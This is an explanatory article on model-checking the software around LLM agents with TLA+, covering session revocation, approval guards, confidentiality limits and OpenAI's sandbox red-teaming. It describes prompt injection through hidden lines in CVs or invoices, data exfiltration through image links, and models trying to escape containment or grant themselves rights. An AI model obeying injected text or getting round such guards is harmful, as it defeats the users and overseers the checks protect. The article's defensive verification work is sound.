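# Model checking the software around large language models: what it can and cannot show about security

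## Software around a language model, and how a model checker works

Model checking is a way of finding design faults in software and hardware. An engineer writes a mathematical description of a system, called a specification. A program called a model checker then works through every situation the specification allows, looking for one that breaks a stated requirement. According to *Can LLMs Write Correct TLA+ Specifications?* (Bisharat, Ortiz and colleagues, 2026), Amazon Web Services has used the specification language TLA+ since 2011 to verify storage and database services such as S3 and DynamoDB. More recently, researchers have applied model checking to AI agents. An agent is a large language model (a neural network that reads and produces text) connected to tools, memory and a loop that lets it act over many steps.

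Some of that research is about plans. *Toward Safe LLM Agents* (Dantas, Nowroozi and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 38 studies and framed the problem as whether the sequence of actions an agent commits to satisfies a safety requirement. A different target is the surrounding code, the ordinary software between the language model and the world, which has to work correctly whatever the plan is.

In *Harness Engineering*, Barbaste, Darrigol and colleagues (2026) call the software around a language model the harness. They read roughly four million lines of source code from eleven agents, most of them coding assistants such as Anthropic's Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex CLI. The amount of code concerned with safety varies enormously between agents. Mini-SWE-Agent, a research baseline of about 100 lines, has only limits on cost and number of steps, while the approval module alone in Hermes, an agent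 from Nous Research, has 3,200 lines.

### One message through an agent

Suppose a user sends an agent a chat message asking it to read today's invoices and pay the small ones. The surrounding code must first check whether this sender may talk to the agent. OpenClaw, a gateway that connects an agent to several messaging channels, does this with a list of permitted senders and a pairing procedure for new ones. The code then finds or creates a session, the record that ties this conversation to this user, along with any credential (a token or key) that the agent may use on the user's behalf. It assembles a prompt from its own instructions, the conversation so far, the list of available tools and the new message, and passes it to the language model.

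The language model returns text. Some of that text may be a tool call, which is a structured request such as "pay invoice 118, £40". Anthropic's *How tool use works* states that the language model never runs anything itself: it emits the request, other code performs the operation, and the result goes back into the conversation.

The software runs a series of checks between a request and the operation. *A Governance-Aware Large Language Model Orchestrated Agentic Digital Twin* (2026), which describes a decision-support system for electricity control rooms, sets out their order in unusually concrete terms. The code parses the request, looks the tool up on a whitelist, checks the arguments against a schema, drops repeated calls, classifies the side effects and decides whether to hold the call back. After these checks, it executes the call, summarises and validates the output, and writes an audit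 record. A budget limits how many times the loop repeats.

Most of the security depends on the permission check. The condition that the code tests before allowing an action is called a guard. In *Agentao* (2026), a runtime for embedding agents in other programs, the permission engine can allow a call, deny it or send it for confirmation, depending on the active mode, the tool, the arguments and the host's policy. *Beyond Autonomy* (2026) adds a scope check for business systems that serve many customers, so that a request for one customer cannot reach another customer's data, whatever the language model wrote.

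If the call needs confirmation, the code pauses and prompts the user. An approval is a person's recorded consent to one particular tool call, though many products also let users give broader consent. Gemini CLI, Google's coding agent, lets the user approve once, approve always or reject. Barbaste and colleagues found that Mistral Vibe keeps its "always allow" grants from one session to the next, so a grant can allow tool calls days later.

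The language model's only contribution to this sequence is the text in the middle, which specifies whether to call a tool, which one, and with what arguments. Ordinary code handles the sender check, session lookup, parsing, permission check, recording of approvals and execution. This code follows fixed rules, although the rules operate on arguments that the language model chose. Some products also give a language model part of the checking. In Codex, a language-model session called Guardian reviews commands that would otherwise need a user's approval, and OpenHands, an open-source agent, can have the language model rate the risk of its own actions. *Delegation Without Trust* (2026), a study of authorization among agents, treats keeping the language model out of such decisions as the requirement that all its others depend on, because otherwise an attacker who controls the language model would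 also control access.

An attacker can get that control through prompt injection, which is text from an untrusted source that the language model follows as if it were an instruction. *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, a December 2025 post by David C for the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, gives the example of a job applicant who hides a line in a CV telling the recruiter's system to approve it for interview. An invoice could carry a hidden line about payment in the same way. The weakness exists because language models predict the next token from everything in the prompt, with no built-in boundary between instructions and data. David C thinks it quite possible that it will never be fully fixed, and he advises putting the effort into deterministic safeguards that limit what the system can do after an injection succeeds.

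### States, steps and behaviours

Those safeguards allow or block a call based on the call itself and on whether the session is still open, whether someone consented to that particular payment, and whether an administrator has withdrawn the credential. These facts can change in any order, and TLA+ was made for describing systems like this.

Its creator is the computer scientist Leslie Lamport, and the basic vocabulary is his. A state assigns a value to every variable in the description. A step is a pair of consecutive states, and a behaviour is a sequence of states, one possible history of the system. As Lamport, in *A High-Level View of TLA+*, explains, two formulas are enough to fix which behaviours are possible: an initial condition, conventionally named Init, and a next-state relation, Next, which is true of exactly the steps the system may take. The usual way of joining them is

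Spec ≜ Init ∧ □[Next]<sub>vars</sub>

Here ≜ means "is defined as", ∧ means "and", and the box □ means "always". A behaviour satisfies the formula if it starts in a state satisfying Init and every step either satisfies Next or leaves all the variables (vars) unchanged. Next describes the steps the system may take, but the formula so far does not require it to take any of them.

Requirements are formulas too. An invariant is a condition that must hold in every reachable state, meaning every state that some permitted behaviour passes through. Invariants are one kind of safety property. A safety property requires that something bad never happens, for instance that no payment runs without an approval. A liveness property requires that something good eventually happens, for instance that every approved payment eventually runs. *Specifications and Properties in TLA+* (2020) explains that a finite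 stretch of behaviour can violate a safety property, while only an infinite behaviour can violate a liveness property. Once an unapproved payment has run, no later event undoes the violation, whereas an approved payment that has not run yet might still run.

Liveness properties need an extra assumption, called fairness, that the system does not stop when it could go on. Lamport notes that engineers often leave fairness out, and that a specification without it can still catch errors of commission, where the system does something wrong, but not errors of omission, where it fails to do something it should. Most security requirements on an agent forbid something, so they are safety properties and can be checked without fairness. Revocation can be either kind, depending on how the requirement is worded. *Delegation Without Trust* calls for a withdrawal of authority to reach the points of enforcement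 promptly. If "promptly" means "eventually", this is a liveness property, but if it means "before the agent's next tool call", it is a safety property and more useful.

A TLA+ property also either holds for every behaviour or fails. TLA+ therefore cannot express a requirement that 99% of behaviours end well, or that the language model resists most injected instructions. All-or-nothing properties suit a permission check, which ought to work every time.

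### A session and its credential

In *AgentRFC*, Zheng and Zhang (2026) propose eleven security principles for agent protocols, the published rules by which agents connect to tools and to one another. One principle is that closing a session must revoke its credentials. They report that the Model Context Protocol, a widely used standard for connecting language models to tools, has no such revocation. The standard recommends that tokens expire but does not require it, so they class the gap as missing hardening rather than a breach of the standard.

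Two variables are enough, one for whether the session is open or closed and one for whether the credential is live or revoked. The invariant is that if the session is closed, the credential is revoked.

| Session | Credential | Does the invariant hold? |
|---|---|---|
| open | live | Yes. The agent is at work. |
| open | revoked | Yes. Someone withdrew the credential early, and the invariant makes no demand on open sessions. |
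| closed | revoked | Yes. |
| closed | live | No. Whoever holds the credential can go on using it. |

The table lists what is conceivable. Which of the four the system can actually reach depends on its steps. Here is a specification with a fault in it, in the plain-text form of TLA+, where `==` means "is defined as", `/\` means "and", `\/` means "or", `=>` means "implies", and a prime marks the value of a variable after the step:

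```
VARIABLES session, credential
vars == <<session, credential>>

Init   == session = "closed" /\ credential = "revoked"

Open   == /\ session = "closed"
          /\ session' = "open"
          /\ credential' = "live"

Revoke == /\ credential = "live"
          /\ credential' = "revoked"
          /\ UNCHANGED session

Close  == /\ session = "open"
          /\ session' = "closed"
          /\ UNCHANGED credential

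Next   == Open \/ Revoke \/ Close
Spec   == Init /\ [][Next]_vars

ClosedMeansRevoked ==
    session = "closed" => credential = "revoked"
```

The first line of each action is its guard, a condition that must hold before the step can happen. Close, for example, can happen only when the session is open. `UNCHANGED` means a variable keeps its value through the step. Revoke represents an administrator withdrawing the credential or the credential expiring, and can happen whenever the credential is live. The fault is in the last line of Close, which leaves the credential unchanged when the session closes. A programmer could easily make this mistake, because each of the three actions looks reasonable by itself.

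TLC, the usual model checker for TLA+, finds the fault by brute force. *Model Checking TLA+ Specifications* (Yu, Manolios and Lamport, 1999) describes the algorithm. TLC keeps a set of the states it has seen and a queue of states whose successors it has yet to examine. It generates the initial states, checks them against the invariant and adds them to both. Then it repeatedly takes the state at the front of the queue, computes every state that one step can lead to, and discards those it has seen before. It checks each new state against the invariant and, if the state passes, adds it to the set and the queue with a pointer back to the state it came from. The search ends when the queue is empty or a check fails.

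On the faulty specification this takes moments. The only initial state is closed and revoked, and the only possible step from there is Open, which leads to open and live. That state satisfies the invariant and joins the queue. When TLC takes it off again, Close leads to closed and live, and the invariant is false. Following the pointers backwards gives the counterexample, a behaviour that ends in a violation:

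1. session closed, credential revoked (the initial state)
2. session open, credential live (after Open)
3. session closed, credential live (after Close)

Because the search goes outward one step at a time, no route to a violation is shorter than the one it finds first. The 1999 version of TLC lost that guarantee when it ran several processor threads in parallel. A later Revoke step could correct the violation, but the specification would still fail, because the invariant must hold in every reachable state and the credential is usable until it is revoked.

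The fix changes the last line of Close from `UNCHANGED credential` to `credential' = "revoked"`. TLC now starts from closed and revoked and reaches open and live. From there, Revoke leads to one new state, open and revoked. Every other step leads back to a state TLC has already found. The queue is empty after three states, all of which satisfy the invariant, and the state in the fourth row of the table is no longer reachable.

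The repaired Close changes both variables in a single step, which real code may not be able to do. If the session is stored in one database and the credential in another, closing takes two writes, and the specification should then have two steps. If the code closes the session before revoking the credential, the system briefly passes through the forbidden state. Revoking the credential first is safe because an open session with a revoked credential is harmless. An engineer can build the safe order into the specification by leaving the credential unchanged in Close and adding `credential = "revoked"` to its guard, so that a session cannot close until its credential is revoked.

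### More sessions, more states

Real systems have many sessions at once. Modeling them in TLA+ requires only a small change to the specification. `session` and `credential` become tables with one entry per session, each action applies to some session s, and the invariant begins "for every s". The search takes much more computation, however, because any state of one session can occur alongside any state of another.

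| Sessions | Conceivable states (4ⁿ) | Reachable states after the repair (3ⁿ) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4 | 3 |
| 2 | 16 | 9 |
| 3 | 64 | 27 |
| 5 | 1,024 | 243 |
| 10 | 1,048,576 | 59,049 |
| 20 | about 1.1 trillion | about 3.5 billion |

Every added detail multiplies these numbers. If each session also has an approval that is absent, pending or granted, one session has 12 conceivable states instead of 4, and five sessions have 248,832. A queue of incoming messages with no maximum length makes the number infinite, so the search might never end.

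Engineers therefore set bounds, which limit the number of users, agents, messages or other objects in the specification that TLC checks. In the example that Yu and colleagues use, a separate configuration sets the number of processors to three and limits each message queue to a length of three, while the specification itself stays general. Zheng and Zhang use two or three agents and two capabilities. Checks this small can still find errors, because many design faults need only a few participants to occur, but a check that finds none does not rule out errors with more participants. Yu and colleagues could search one specification, of a processor's memory, only with two processors issuing at most one request each, but the search still found an error.

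### Testing, proof and SMT solving

Readers often confuse three other methods with model checking. The first is testing, which runs the real code on inputs and in an order that somebody chose. The faulty Close will pass a test that happens to revoke the credential before closing the session, and Bisharat and colleagues note that standard tests often miss faults that appear only under rare timing. But a test runs the program that people will use, whereas TLC examines a description of it.

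Deductive proof establishes a property by logical argument for any number of sessions, and a program such as TLAPS, the TLA+ proof system, checks each inference. Such proofs take a lot of work. Before TLC existed, an attempt to prove a processor's cache protocol correct took two person-years and produced about 6,000 lines of proof. Yu and colleagues built TLC partly so that engineers could eliminate false invariants before trying to prove them.

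A satisfiability modulo theories (SMT) solver takes a single formula about numbers, strings and similar data and looks for values that make it true, or shows that none exist. It works well for questions about one decision, such as whether any request could satisfy a permission rule without coming from the owner. It has no built-in way to represent steps, so for a question about what happens after a session closes, a person or a model checker built on the solver must write the sequence of states into the formula.

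## The argument for specifying the surrounding code

The session specification above contains no language model, because none of its actions depends on what the agent writes. A specification of tool calls must represent the source of those calls, but nobody can write down what a neural network will produce for every possible prompt. In *Can Formal Methods Apply to Agent Security?* (February 2026), Joe B suggests specifying the language model as a process that may return any string at every step. The engineer then checks whether the surrounding code stays safe whatever string is returned.

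The argument for working this way has four premises:

1. The language model can affect the world only through the surrounding code.
2. The surrounding code is a state machine small enough for someone to describe.
3. In that description, an arbitrary choice among all possible outputs can stand in for the language model.
4. The security requirement is a safety property.

If all four are true, an invariant that holds for arbitrary output applies to every language model connected to the code, including one that an attacker controls through prompt injection and one that the vendor has not yet released. Measuring how often a particular language model resists injection does not give this assurance, because the next version may do worse.

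### Arbitrary output in TLA+

The specification below is for the agent that pays invoices. `Calls` is the set of payment requests the parser accepts. `\E c \in Calls` means "for some c in Calls", `#` means "is not equal to", `\cup` joins two sets and `{}` is the empty set.

```
CONSTANTS Calls, None
ASSUME None \notin Calls
VARIABLES request, approved, paid
vars == <<request, approved, paid>>

Init    == request = None /\ approved = {} /\ paid = {}

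Output  == /\ \E c \in Calls : request' = c
           /\ UNCHANGED <<approved, paid>>

Approve == /\ request # None
           /\ approved' = approved \cup {request}
           /\ UNCHANGED <<request, paid>>

Pay     == /\ request \in approved
           /\ paid' = paid \cup {request}
           /\ UNCHANGED <<request, approved>>

Next    == Output \/ Approve \/ Pay
Spec    == Init /\ [][Next]_vars

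PaidMeansApproved == paid \subseteq approved
```

Only the `Output` action represents the language model. It leaves out prompts, training and the user's wishes, and can change the current request to any member of `Calls` in any state. `Approve` represents the user consenting to the current request, and the guard of `Pay` requires that consent.

With three possible invoices, TLC finds 82 reachable states. Each invoice is unapproved, approved or paid, which gives 27 combinations. Any of the three invoices can be the current request, which makes 81 states, and the initial state, with no request, is the last one. The invariant holds in all 82 states. If a programmer weakens the guard of `Pay` to `request # None`, TLC reports an unapproved payment after two steps, Output and then Pay.

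### Why the result holds for every language model

Let O be the set of all outputs, and let L(h) ⊆ O be the set of outputs that a language model L can produce after a history h. The proof allows L to pick its words partly at random, so L(h) may contain many outputs. Let B(L) be the behaviours of the surrounding code when it is connected to L, and let B(O) be its behaviours under arbitrary output.

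Every behaviour in B(L) is also in B(O), that is, B(L) ⊆ B(O). Any behaviour in B(L) begins in a state that satisfies Init, which is the same in both systems. Each later step is either a step of the surrounding code, also the same in both, or a step in which L produces an output from L(h). That output is a member of O, so arbitrary choice could have produced it at the same point. Arbitrary output therefore permits the whole behaviour.

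Now let P be the set of all behaviours in which no unapproved payment happens. When TLC accepts the specification, it has established that B(O) ⊆ P. It follows that

B(L) ⊆ B(O) ⊆ P

and no behaviour of the code with L attached contains an unapproved payment. Clarkson and Schneider (2009), in *Hyperproperties*, use the name "trace property" for any requirement that one can judge a single behaviour at a time. A system satisfies a trace property if all its behaviours do, so taking behaviours away can never turn a pass into a failure. Connecting a real language model in place of the arbitrary choice only takes behaviours away.

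### Liveness

Liveness properties fail to carry over because they seldom pass the check without an extra assumption about the language model. The last line of the proof would still apply to them, since they are also trace properties.

Suppose the requirement is that the agent eventually asks to pay every invoice. If the model's output is arbitrary, the agent can ask to pay the same invoice forever, so TLC rejects the specification. An engineer can make it pass by adding a fairness assumption that every possible request eventually occurs. But a real language model may well get stuck repeating itself, and the specification now excludes that behaviour. B(L) is then no longer a subset of the behaviours that TLC checked, so the first step of the proof no longer holds.

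Some liveness properties require fairness assumptions only about ordinary code. If a background process delivers revocations, and the specification assumes it keeps running, then "every revocation eventually arrives" can still hold for any language model. But the specification can't show that the agent will finish its job, and a system that refuses every payment still satisfies `PaidMeansApproved`.

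Dantas and colleagues describe an experiment with a similar outcome. Agents carried out transactions on a benchmark called τ-Bench, and a runtime check blocked 94% of their unsafe actions. In most settings the agents still completed fewer than 5% of tasks both safely and correctly, partly because they found other unsafe routes that the check didn't block. Only one study has reported this, and Dantas and colleagues want it replicated.

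### Confidentiality

Clarkson and Schneider's examples of safety properties include access control, where every operation must be within the requester's rights, and a rule that the system may not write to the network after reading from a file. The file rule would prevent an agent from sending a stolen document over the network, but it would also block legitimate documents.

Confidentiality in the strict sense is different, because it requires what Goguen and Meseguer called non-interference: the commands of users with access to secrets must have no effect on what other users observe. Nobody can tell from a single behaviour whether a system meets this requirement. If customer B's screen shows the number 1, that may be a leak of customer A's data or a coincidence, and telling which requires knowing what B would have seen if A's data had been different.

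Clarkson and Schneider use the term "hyperproperties" for requirements on a system's whole set of behaviours. They give an example of one that a system can stop satisfying when some of its behaviours are removed. The system holds a secret bit and arbitrarily chooses whether to output 0, 1 or the secret bit. The policy is that the possible outputs must not depend on the secret.

| System | Possible outputs if the secret is 0 | Possible outputs if the secret is 1 | Policy satisfied? |
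|---|---|---|---|
| Arbitrary choice | 0 or 1 | 0 or 1 | Yes |
| Always outputs the secret | 0 | 1 | No |

Assuming that a language model can output any text is the most pessimistic assumption for a safety property, but it is too lenient for some confidentiality policies. For example, an agent might serve both A and B under a policy that the texts B might receive must not depend on A's bank balance. If the output is arbitrary, B might receive any text whatever the balance is, so the policy holds. A real language model that copies A's balance into its reply to B violates the policy, even though everything it does is also possible under arbitrary output.

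Changing the definition of confidentiality replaces one problem with another. Generalized non-interference requires that, for any two behaviours, a third combines the secret inputs of one with the public events of the other. A real language model produces only some of the outputs that arbitrary output allows, so that third behaviour may be missing, and a system that passes under arbitrary output may fail with a real model. Observational determinism requires that if two behaviours look the same to B at the start, they continue to look the same to B. Removing behaviours cannot violate this requirement, so a pass would carry over to a real model. But if B can read the language model's replies, the system never passes under arbitrary output, because two behaviours that begin identically can lead to different text.

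This limits the argument in practice. In *Systems Security Foundations for Agentic Computing*, Christodorescu, Fernandes and colleagues (2025) classified 11 real attacks on agents by the security principles each violated. More of the attacks violated secure information flow than any other principle.

One remedy is to check two copies of the system at once. Clarkson and Schneider prove that if some fixed number k of behaviours is always enough to expose a violation, an engineer can check the requirement as an ordinary safety property of k copies running side by side. This construction is called self-composition, and *Temporal Logics for Hyperproperties* (2014) builds a model-checking method on it. Lamport and Schneider address the same problem for TLA, the logic beneath TLA+, in *Verifying Hyperproperties With TLA* (2021).

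For the agent, both copies would receive the same messages from B but hold different data for A, and the invariant would be that B sees the same thing in each. If the language model's outputs were chosen arbitrarily and separately in each copy, B's replies would differ for reasons unrelated to A. The specification therefore has to pick one arbitrary table from prompts to outputs at the start and use it in both copies. B's view can then differ only if A's data got into one of B's prompts or reached B through the code. Using two copies also makes the search larger. The five sessions in the earlier example had 243 reachable states, and two copies have up to 59,049, before counting the possible tables.

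An easier remedy is to replace confidentiality with a stricter safety property, for instance that no prompt in B's session ever contains data labelled as A's. TLC can check this under arbitrary output, so the result holds whatever the real language model writes. Because code cannot determine which words in a reply came from A's data, everything the language model writes in A's session must be labelled as A's, including notes it saves to a shared memory. The property also forbids harmless uses, such as telling B the average balance of all customers.

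### Actions that do not pass through the guard

A language model is a file of numbers that other software runs, so in a narrow sense it acts only through code. But the argument also requires every action to go through the specified code and its guards, a property security engineers call complete mediation.

Christodorescu and colleagues warn that guarding only the tool calls can leave gaps. An operating system has several layers between a program and the hardware where rules can be enforced, whereas an agent goes directly from a prompt to a tool. A browser agent's tool calls may be clicks and keystrokes, and a rule about clicks does not help if the guard cannot identify which click pays an invoice. One system they describe, ceLLMate, enforces its rules on the web requests that the clicks produce. Two others, CaMeL and FIDES, have the agent first write a program for the whole task, so that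 other software can analyse the program before running it. A shell tool, which lets a coding agent run commands, raises the same difficulty because the guard inspects a single command, which can start a program that does many things the guard never inspects.

Replies can also be actions. If a chat window loads images automatically, a reply can include an image address containing a customer's balance, and loading the image sends the balance to whoever owns the address without any tool call. A specification whose only outputs are tool calls has no step for this, so TLC would not detect the leak.

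The user is another channel for attacks. Christodorescu and colleagues list human weakness as a factor in two of their 11 attacks, one of them against OpenAI's browser agent Operator. In the invoice specification, `Approve` can happen for any request, so the invariant holds even if the language model's output has persuaded the user to approve a fraudulent one.

Model checking cannot reveal a channel that the specification omits, so people have to look for it in the real system. OpenAI's recent containment proposals rely heavily on this kind of search. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* (28 September 2026) calls for structured safety documentation before a developer continues any frontier run of reinforcement learning (training by reward). Ideally the documentation would amount to a safety case, a structured, evidence-based argument about risk like those the aviation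 and nuclear industries use. OpenAI treats this as a goal it has yet to reach.

Under OpenAI's guidelines, developers should strengthen the sandboxes (isolated environments) where agents run, the research infrastructure that hosts them, and the network perimeter, according to The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer*. They should do this through repeated red-teaming, in which versions of the model from the training run itself are used to try to break out. Developers should also attack every service the model could touch during training, such as an internet cache, and store agents' transcripts where nobody can alter them. Bu Shuqing (卜淑情), in *OpenAI发布AI训练安全准则*, adds that someone from another team must look for holes in the safety case and write a dissenting report, and that each senior reviewer can veto the run.

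Neither account mentions formal specifications or model checking. The evidence for containment is that capable attackers tried to get out and failed. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 2026) describes the same approach in operation. Sandboxes restrict what the model may do, virtual machines separate it from the underlying computer, and network perimeters cut the whole cluster off from the internet. Teams of OpenAI's strongest models continually try to reach the live internet or contact agents they are supposed to be isolated from.

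An engineer could state the safety property "no agent in one sandbox ever receives a message from an agent in another" as an invariant and check the design of the messaging system against it. This check would complement the red-teaming but not replace it, because an escape may use a bug in a virtual machine or network service that the engineer assumed would work correctly.

### Describing the code and its inputs

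In practice, a TLA+ specification of an agent covers only the parts that make security decisions, such as sessions, permissions and approvals. As Joe B points out, the result then does not cover any code path or data flow that the engineer left out. The surrounding code is "small enough to describe" only if the omissions are harmless, and deciding that takes judgement.

Some of the rules may not exist when the engineer writes the specification. In an example from Christodorescu and colleagues, a user asks a browser agent to post a comment saying that the work is done on issue 745 in GitLab, a site for managing software projects. The agent needs to open that issue and write in its comment box, and it should have no other access. If the user then asks for a summary of the issue, the agent's rights should change. No developer wrote these rules in advance, so a program has to infer them from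 the user's request. A specification can hold the current rules in a variable, and TLC can check that the guard enforces them, but it cannot check that they match what the user meant. If a language model infers the rules, the specification has to treat them as arbitrary output too, including the case where the model grants itself every right.

TLC cannot try every possible output string, because there are infinitely many, so the invoice specification uses the requests that the parser produces. This is sound as long as the parser turns every string, however malformed, into a member of `Calls` or into nothing. If the parser sometimes read one request as two, the argument would fail, and TLC would not detect the error because it does not examine the parser.

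Allowing the language model to output anything also produces counterexamples that are too unlikely to matter. Joe B regards these as hard to tell apart from real design flaws in practice. Suppose the code accepts any request that carries the right session token, and the token is a random 128-bit number. The set of all outputs includes the right token, so TLC finds a behaviour in which the language model guesses it, although the chance of that is about 1 in 3.4 × 10³⁸ per attempt.

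An engineer can remove the counterexample by restricting the language model to tokens that have appeared in its prompt. The conclusion then covers only language models that do not guess tokens, but that is a very safe assumption. It would be much riskier to exclude a counterexample on the grounds that no sensible language model would call the tools in that order, because an attacker who can write part of the prompt can suggest that order.

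### Querying a graph instead

Joe B doubts that a full state machine is the right tool for most agent systems. His example is an analyst agent that retrieves personal data and passes it to another agent, which can write to a public channel. Neither agent has a bug, but combining them is dangerous, as are their different assumptions about the data. He thinks it would be hard to capture such mismatches in a fixed specification, especially when the set of agents and tools keeps changing.

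He proposes recording the system as a graph of agents, tools, permissions, data flows and trust boundaries, and searching it for dangerous patterns. In Datalog, a language for recursive queries over a database of facts, the search might look like this, where `:-` means "if" and a comma means "and":

```
reaches(X, Y) :- flow(X, Y).
reaches(X, Z) :- flow(X, Y), reaches(Y, Z).

danger(S, T)  :- untrusted(S), privileged(T), reaches(S, T).
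```

The first two lines define a path of any length. The last line reports every path from an untrusted source to a tool with high privileges. A query like this takes little enough compute to run whenever the configuration changes.

| Situation | Model checker | Graph query |
|---|---|---|
| A credential stays live after its session closes | Finds it | Misses it, because the graph has no order of events |
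| An agent passes personal data to an agent that posts publicly | Finds it if the specification includes both agents and labels the data | Finds it with a rule for personal data, if the graph records both flows |
| An administrator connects a new tool that creates a dangerous path | Misses it until someone updates the specification | Finds it at the next query, if software collects the graph automatically |
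| Untrusted invoices reach the payment tool, but only after a correct approval check | Passes the design | Reports a path, which a person must then dismiss |

Joe B presents his method as a search for known dangerous combinations and does not claim that it proves anything. But if the graph contains every flow and has no path from A's data to B's screen, the data cannot reach B, whatever the language model does. This is a crude form of the confidentiality guarantee that arbitrary output cannot provide.

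Joe B's queries have the opposite weakness of raising too many alarms. An agent that reads untrusted mail and holds a payment tool has a path from one to the other by design, and almost every useful agent has a similar path. His post gives no measurements, so we don't know how many false alarms the queries would raise in a real deployment. He accepts that the case for formal verification is stronger in high-assurance settings with strict compliance requirements. The two methods can also be combined, using queries to find the paths that matter and a specification to cover the guards along them.

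### Amazon's experience

The best-known public record of the effort and results of using TLA+ in industry comes from Amazon Web Services. In *How Amazon Web Services Uses Formal Methods* (2015), Newcombe and colleagues reported that TLA+ had added significant value in all ten large systems they covered. Engineers at all levels of seniority learned it from scratch and got useful results in two to three weeks.

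The most striking fault TLC found was that DynamoDB's replication system could lose data. The shortest behaviour that led to the loss had 35 steps. The design had already been through extensive reviews and testing, and the engineer responsible was convinced that more reviews and testing would not have found the fault. The DynamoDB specification was 939 lines long. A 102-line specification of how another service, Elastic Block Store, manages its volumes exposed three faults.

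Besides finding bugs, Newcombe and colleagues valued the confidence that specifications gave them to make aggressive optimisations. Brooker and Desai gave a similar example in *Systems Correctness Practices at Amazon Web Services* (2025). Specifications of the Aurora database's commit protocol helped engineers reduce a distributed commit from two network round trips to one and a half.

Brooker and Desai are more open about how hard it is to get people to use these methods, and name the steep learning curve and the need for specialist knowledge as the main barriers. Many Amazon teams now write specifications in P, a language that describes a system as communicating state machines and looks more like ordinary programming. Amazon used P when it moved S3 to strong consistency, which guarantees that a read returns the latest write. It also uses other methods alongside its specifications, including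 simulation, randomised testing and proof.

Both papers come from people who championed these methods inside Amazon, and neither compares teams that used them with teams that did not. The systems were also unusually good candidates for specification, because a replication protocol changes slowly and a single fault can destroy many customers' data. An agent's approval logic is usually much simpler than DynamoDB's replication, so a first specification should take less work. But agent products keep adding tools and permissions, and each change that affects a guard requires revising the specification.

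## Permission checks that use OR where AND is needed

A guard often combines several conditions, and a programmer can combine them wrongly. Suppose an agent has a tool that runs commands on a company's server. The company's policy allows a command to run only if it is on an allowlist (a list of permitted commands) and a person has approved it. The code instead runs any command that is on the allowlist or that a person has approved.

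The mistake is easy to make when the code tests for refusal. A programmer who thinks "refuse a command that isn't listed and isn't approved" may write

`if (!listed && !approved) refuse();`

where `!` means "not" and `&&` means "and". This line refuses a command only when both conditions fail, so either one is enough to let it through. By one of De Morgan's laws, the opposite of "listed and approved" is "not listed or not approved", so the correct refusal test uses OR.

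The example is hypothetical, and there seems to be no public report of TLA+ finding this fault in agent software. OpenClaw's TLA+ specifications cover a similar rule, that its riskiest capability, `nodes.run`, requires a command allowlist along with other conditions. The README of their repository, vignesh07's *clawdbot-formal-models*, does not mention a fault in which OR was used instead of AND.

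### The fault in TLA+

The specification below adapts the one for the invoice agent. `Allowlist` is a fixed subset of `Commands`, and `\A c \in executed` means "for every c in executed".

```
CONSTANTS Commands, Allowlist, None
ASSUME Allowlist \subseteq Commands /\ None \notin Commands
VARIABLES request, approved, executed
vars == <<request, approved, executed>>

Init    == request = None /\ approved = {} /\ executed = {}

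Output  == /\ \E c \in Commands : request' = c
           /\ UNCHANGED <<approved, executed>>

Approve == /\ request # None
           /\ approved' = approved \cup {request}
           /\ UNCHANGED <<request, executed>>

Guard   == request \in Allowlist \/ request \in approved

Execute == /\ request # None
           /\ Guard
           /\ executed' = executed \cup {request}
           /\ UNCHANGED <<request, approved>>

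Next    == Output \/ Approve \/ Execute
Spec    == Init /\ [][Next]_vars

ExecutedMeansPermitted ==
    \A c \in executed : c \in Allowlist /\ c \in approved
```

Suppose there are two commands, "status" and "delete", and only "status" is on the allowlist. TLC reports this counterexample:

1. no request, nothing approved, nothing executed (the initial state)
2. the request is "status" (after Output)
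3. "status" has run, and nobody has approved it (after Execute)

TLC stops at the first violation, so this run does not show that the guard also lets "delete" through once someone approves it. With an empty allowlist, the shortest counterexample shows that case in three steps: Output, Approve and Execute.

Changing `\/` to `/\` in `Guard` fixes the error. TLC then finds 13 reachable states, and the invariant holds in all of them. A user can still approve "delete", but it can no longer run.

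The invariant works in this form because no step withdraws an approval. If users could withdraw one, doing so after a command had run legitimately would violate the invariant, so the specification would have to record whether the approval existed when the command ran.

### Why tests miss it

| On the allowlist? | Approved? | Policy (AND) | Code (OR) |
|---|---|---|---|
| no | no | refuse | refuse |
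| no | yes | refuse | **run** |
| yes | no | refuse | **run** |
| yes | yes | run | run |

A developer will probably first test that a listed, approved command runs and that an unlisted, unapproved command doesn't. A guard that uses OR instead of AND passes both tests, because the two operators give different results only when a command is listed but unapproved, or approved but unlisted.

With n conditions there are 2ⁿ cases. A guard that joins the conditions with AND allows only the case where all are true, and one that joins them with OR refuses only the case where all are false, so the two guards differ in 2ⁿ − 2 cases. But a programmer is more likely to get one connective wrong than all of them. A guard that requires the first n − 2 conditions and either of the last two differs from the policy only in the two cases where the first n − 2 are true and exactly one of the last two is true.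 Adding conditions therefore does not make this fault easier to find.

| Conditions | Cases | Cases that differ if every AND becomes OR | Cases that differ if only the last AND becomes OR |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 4 | 2 | 2 |
| 3 | 8 | 6 | 2 |
| 4 | 16 | 14 | 2 |
| 6 | 64 | 62 | 2 |

Suppose a permission check should require all six of its conditions, and each test sets every condition by tossing a coin. If every AND has become OR, a single test misses the fault with probability 1/32. If only the last AND has changed, so that the check requires the first four conditions and either of the last two, ten tests in a row all miss the fault about 73% of the time.

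Choosing the tests deliberately works much better. For a guard with n conditions, one test makes every condition true and expects the command to run. Each of n other tests makes exactly one condition false and expects a refusal. These n + 1 tests, three for the command tool, catch every wrong mixture of AND and OR. In a guard built only from those two connectives, making a true condition false can never turn a refusal into permission. Any case with two or more false conditions can be reached from a tested refusal by making more conditions false, so a guard that passes the tests refuses that case too.

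### The invariant has to come from the policy

Whoever writes those tests must already know that the policy requires both conditions. TLC needs the same information, and an engineer who takes the invariant from the code gives it the wrong one:

```
ExecutedMeansGuard ==
    \A c \in executed : c \in Allowlist \/ c \in approved
```

The faulty specification passes this check because all 25 of its reachable states satisfy the copied invariant, even though 12 of them break the company's policy.

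The same OR is correct in some products, so reading the code more carefully would not show whether it is a bug. Microsoft's *Tool Access Policies* describes an agent whose administrators can write rules that deny a tool, allow it, or ask a person first. If a tool matches both an allow rule and an ask rule, the allow rule takes precedence and the tool runs immediately. Leaving aside deny rules, this design requires only an allow rule or a person's approval, not both.

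OpenClaw's elevated mode lets an agent that normally works in a sandbox run commands on the machine hosting the gateway. OpenClaw's *Elevated Mode* states that the sender must be on the global list and, if the agent has its own list, on that one too: "All gates must pass". An engineer can write an AND invariant from this requirement without reading the source code.

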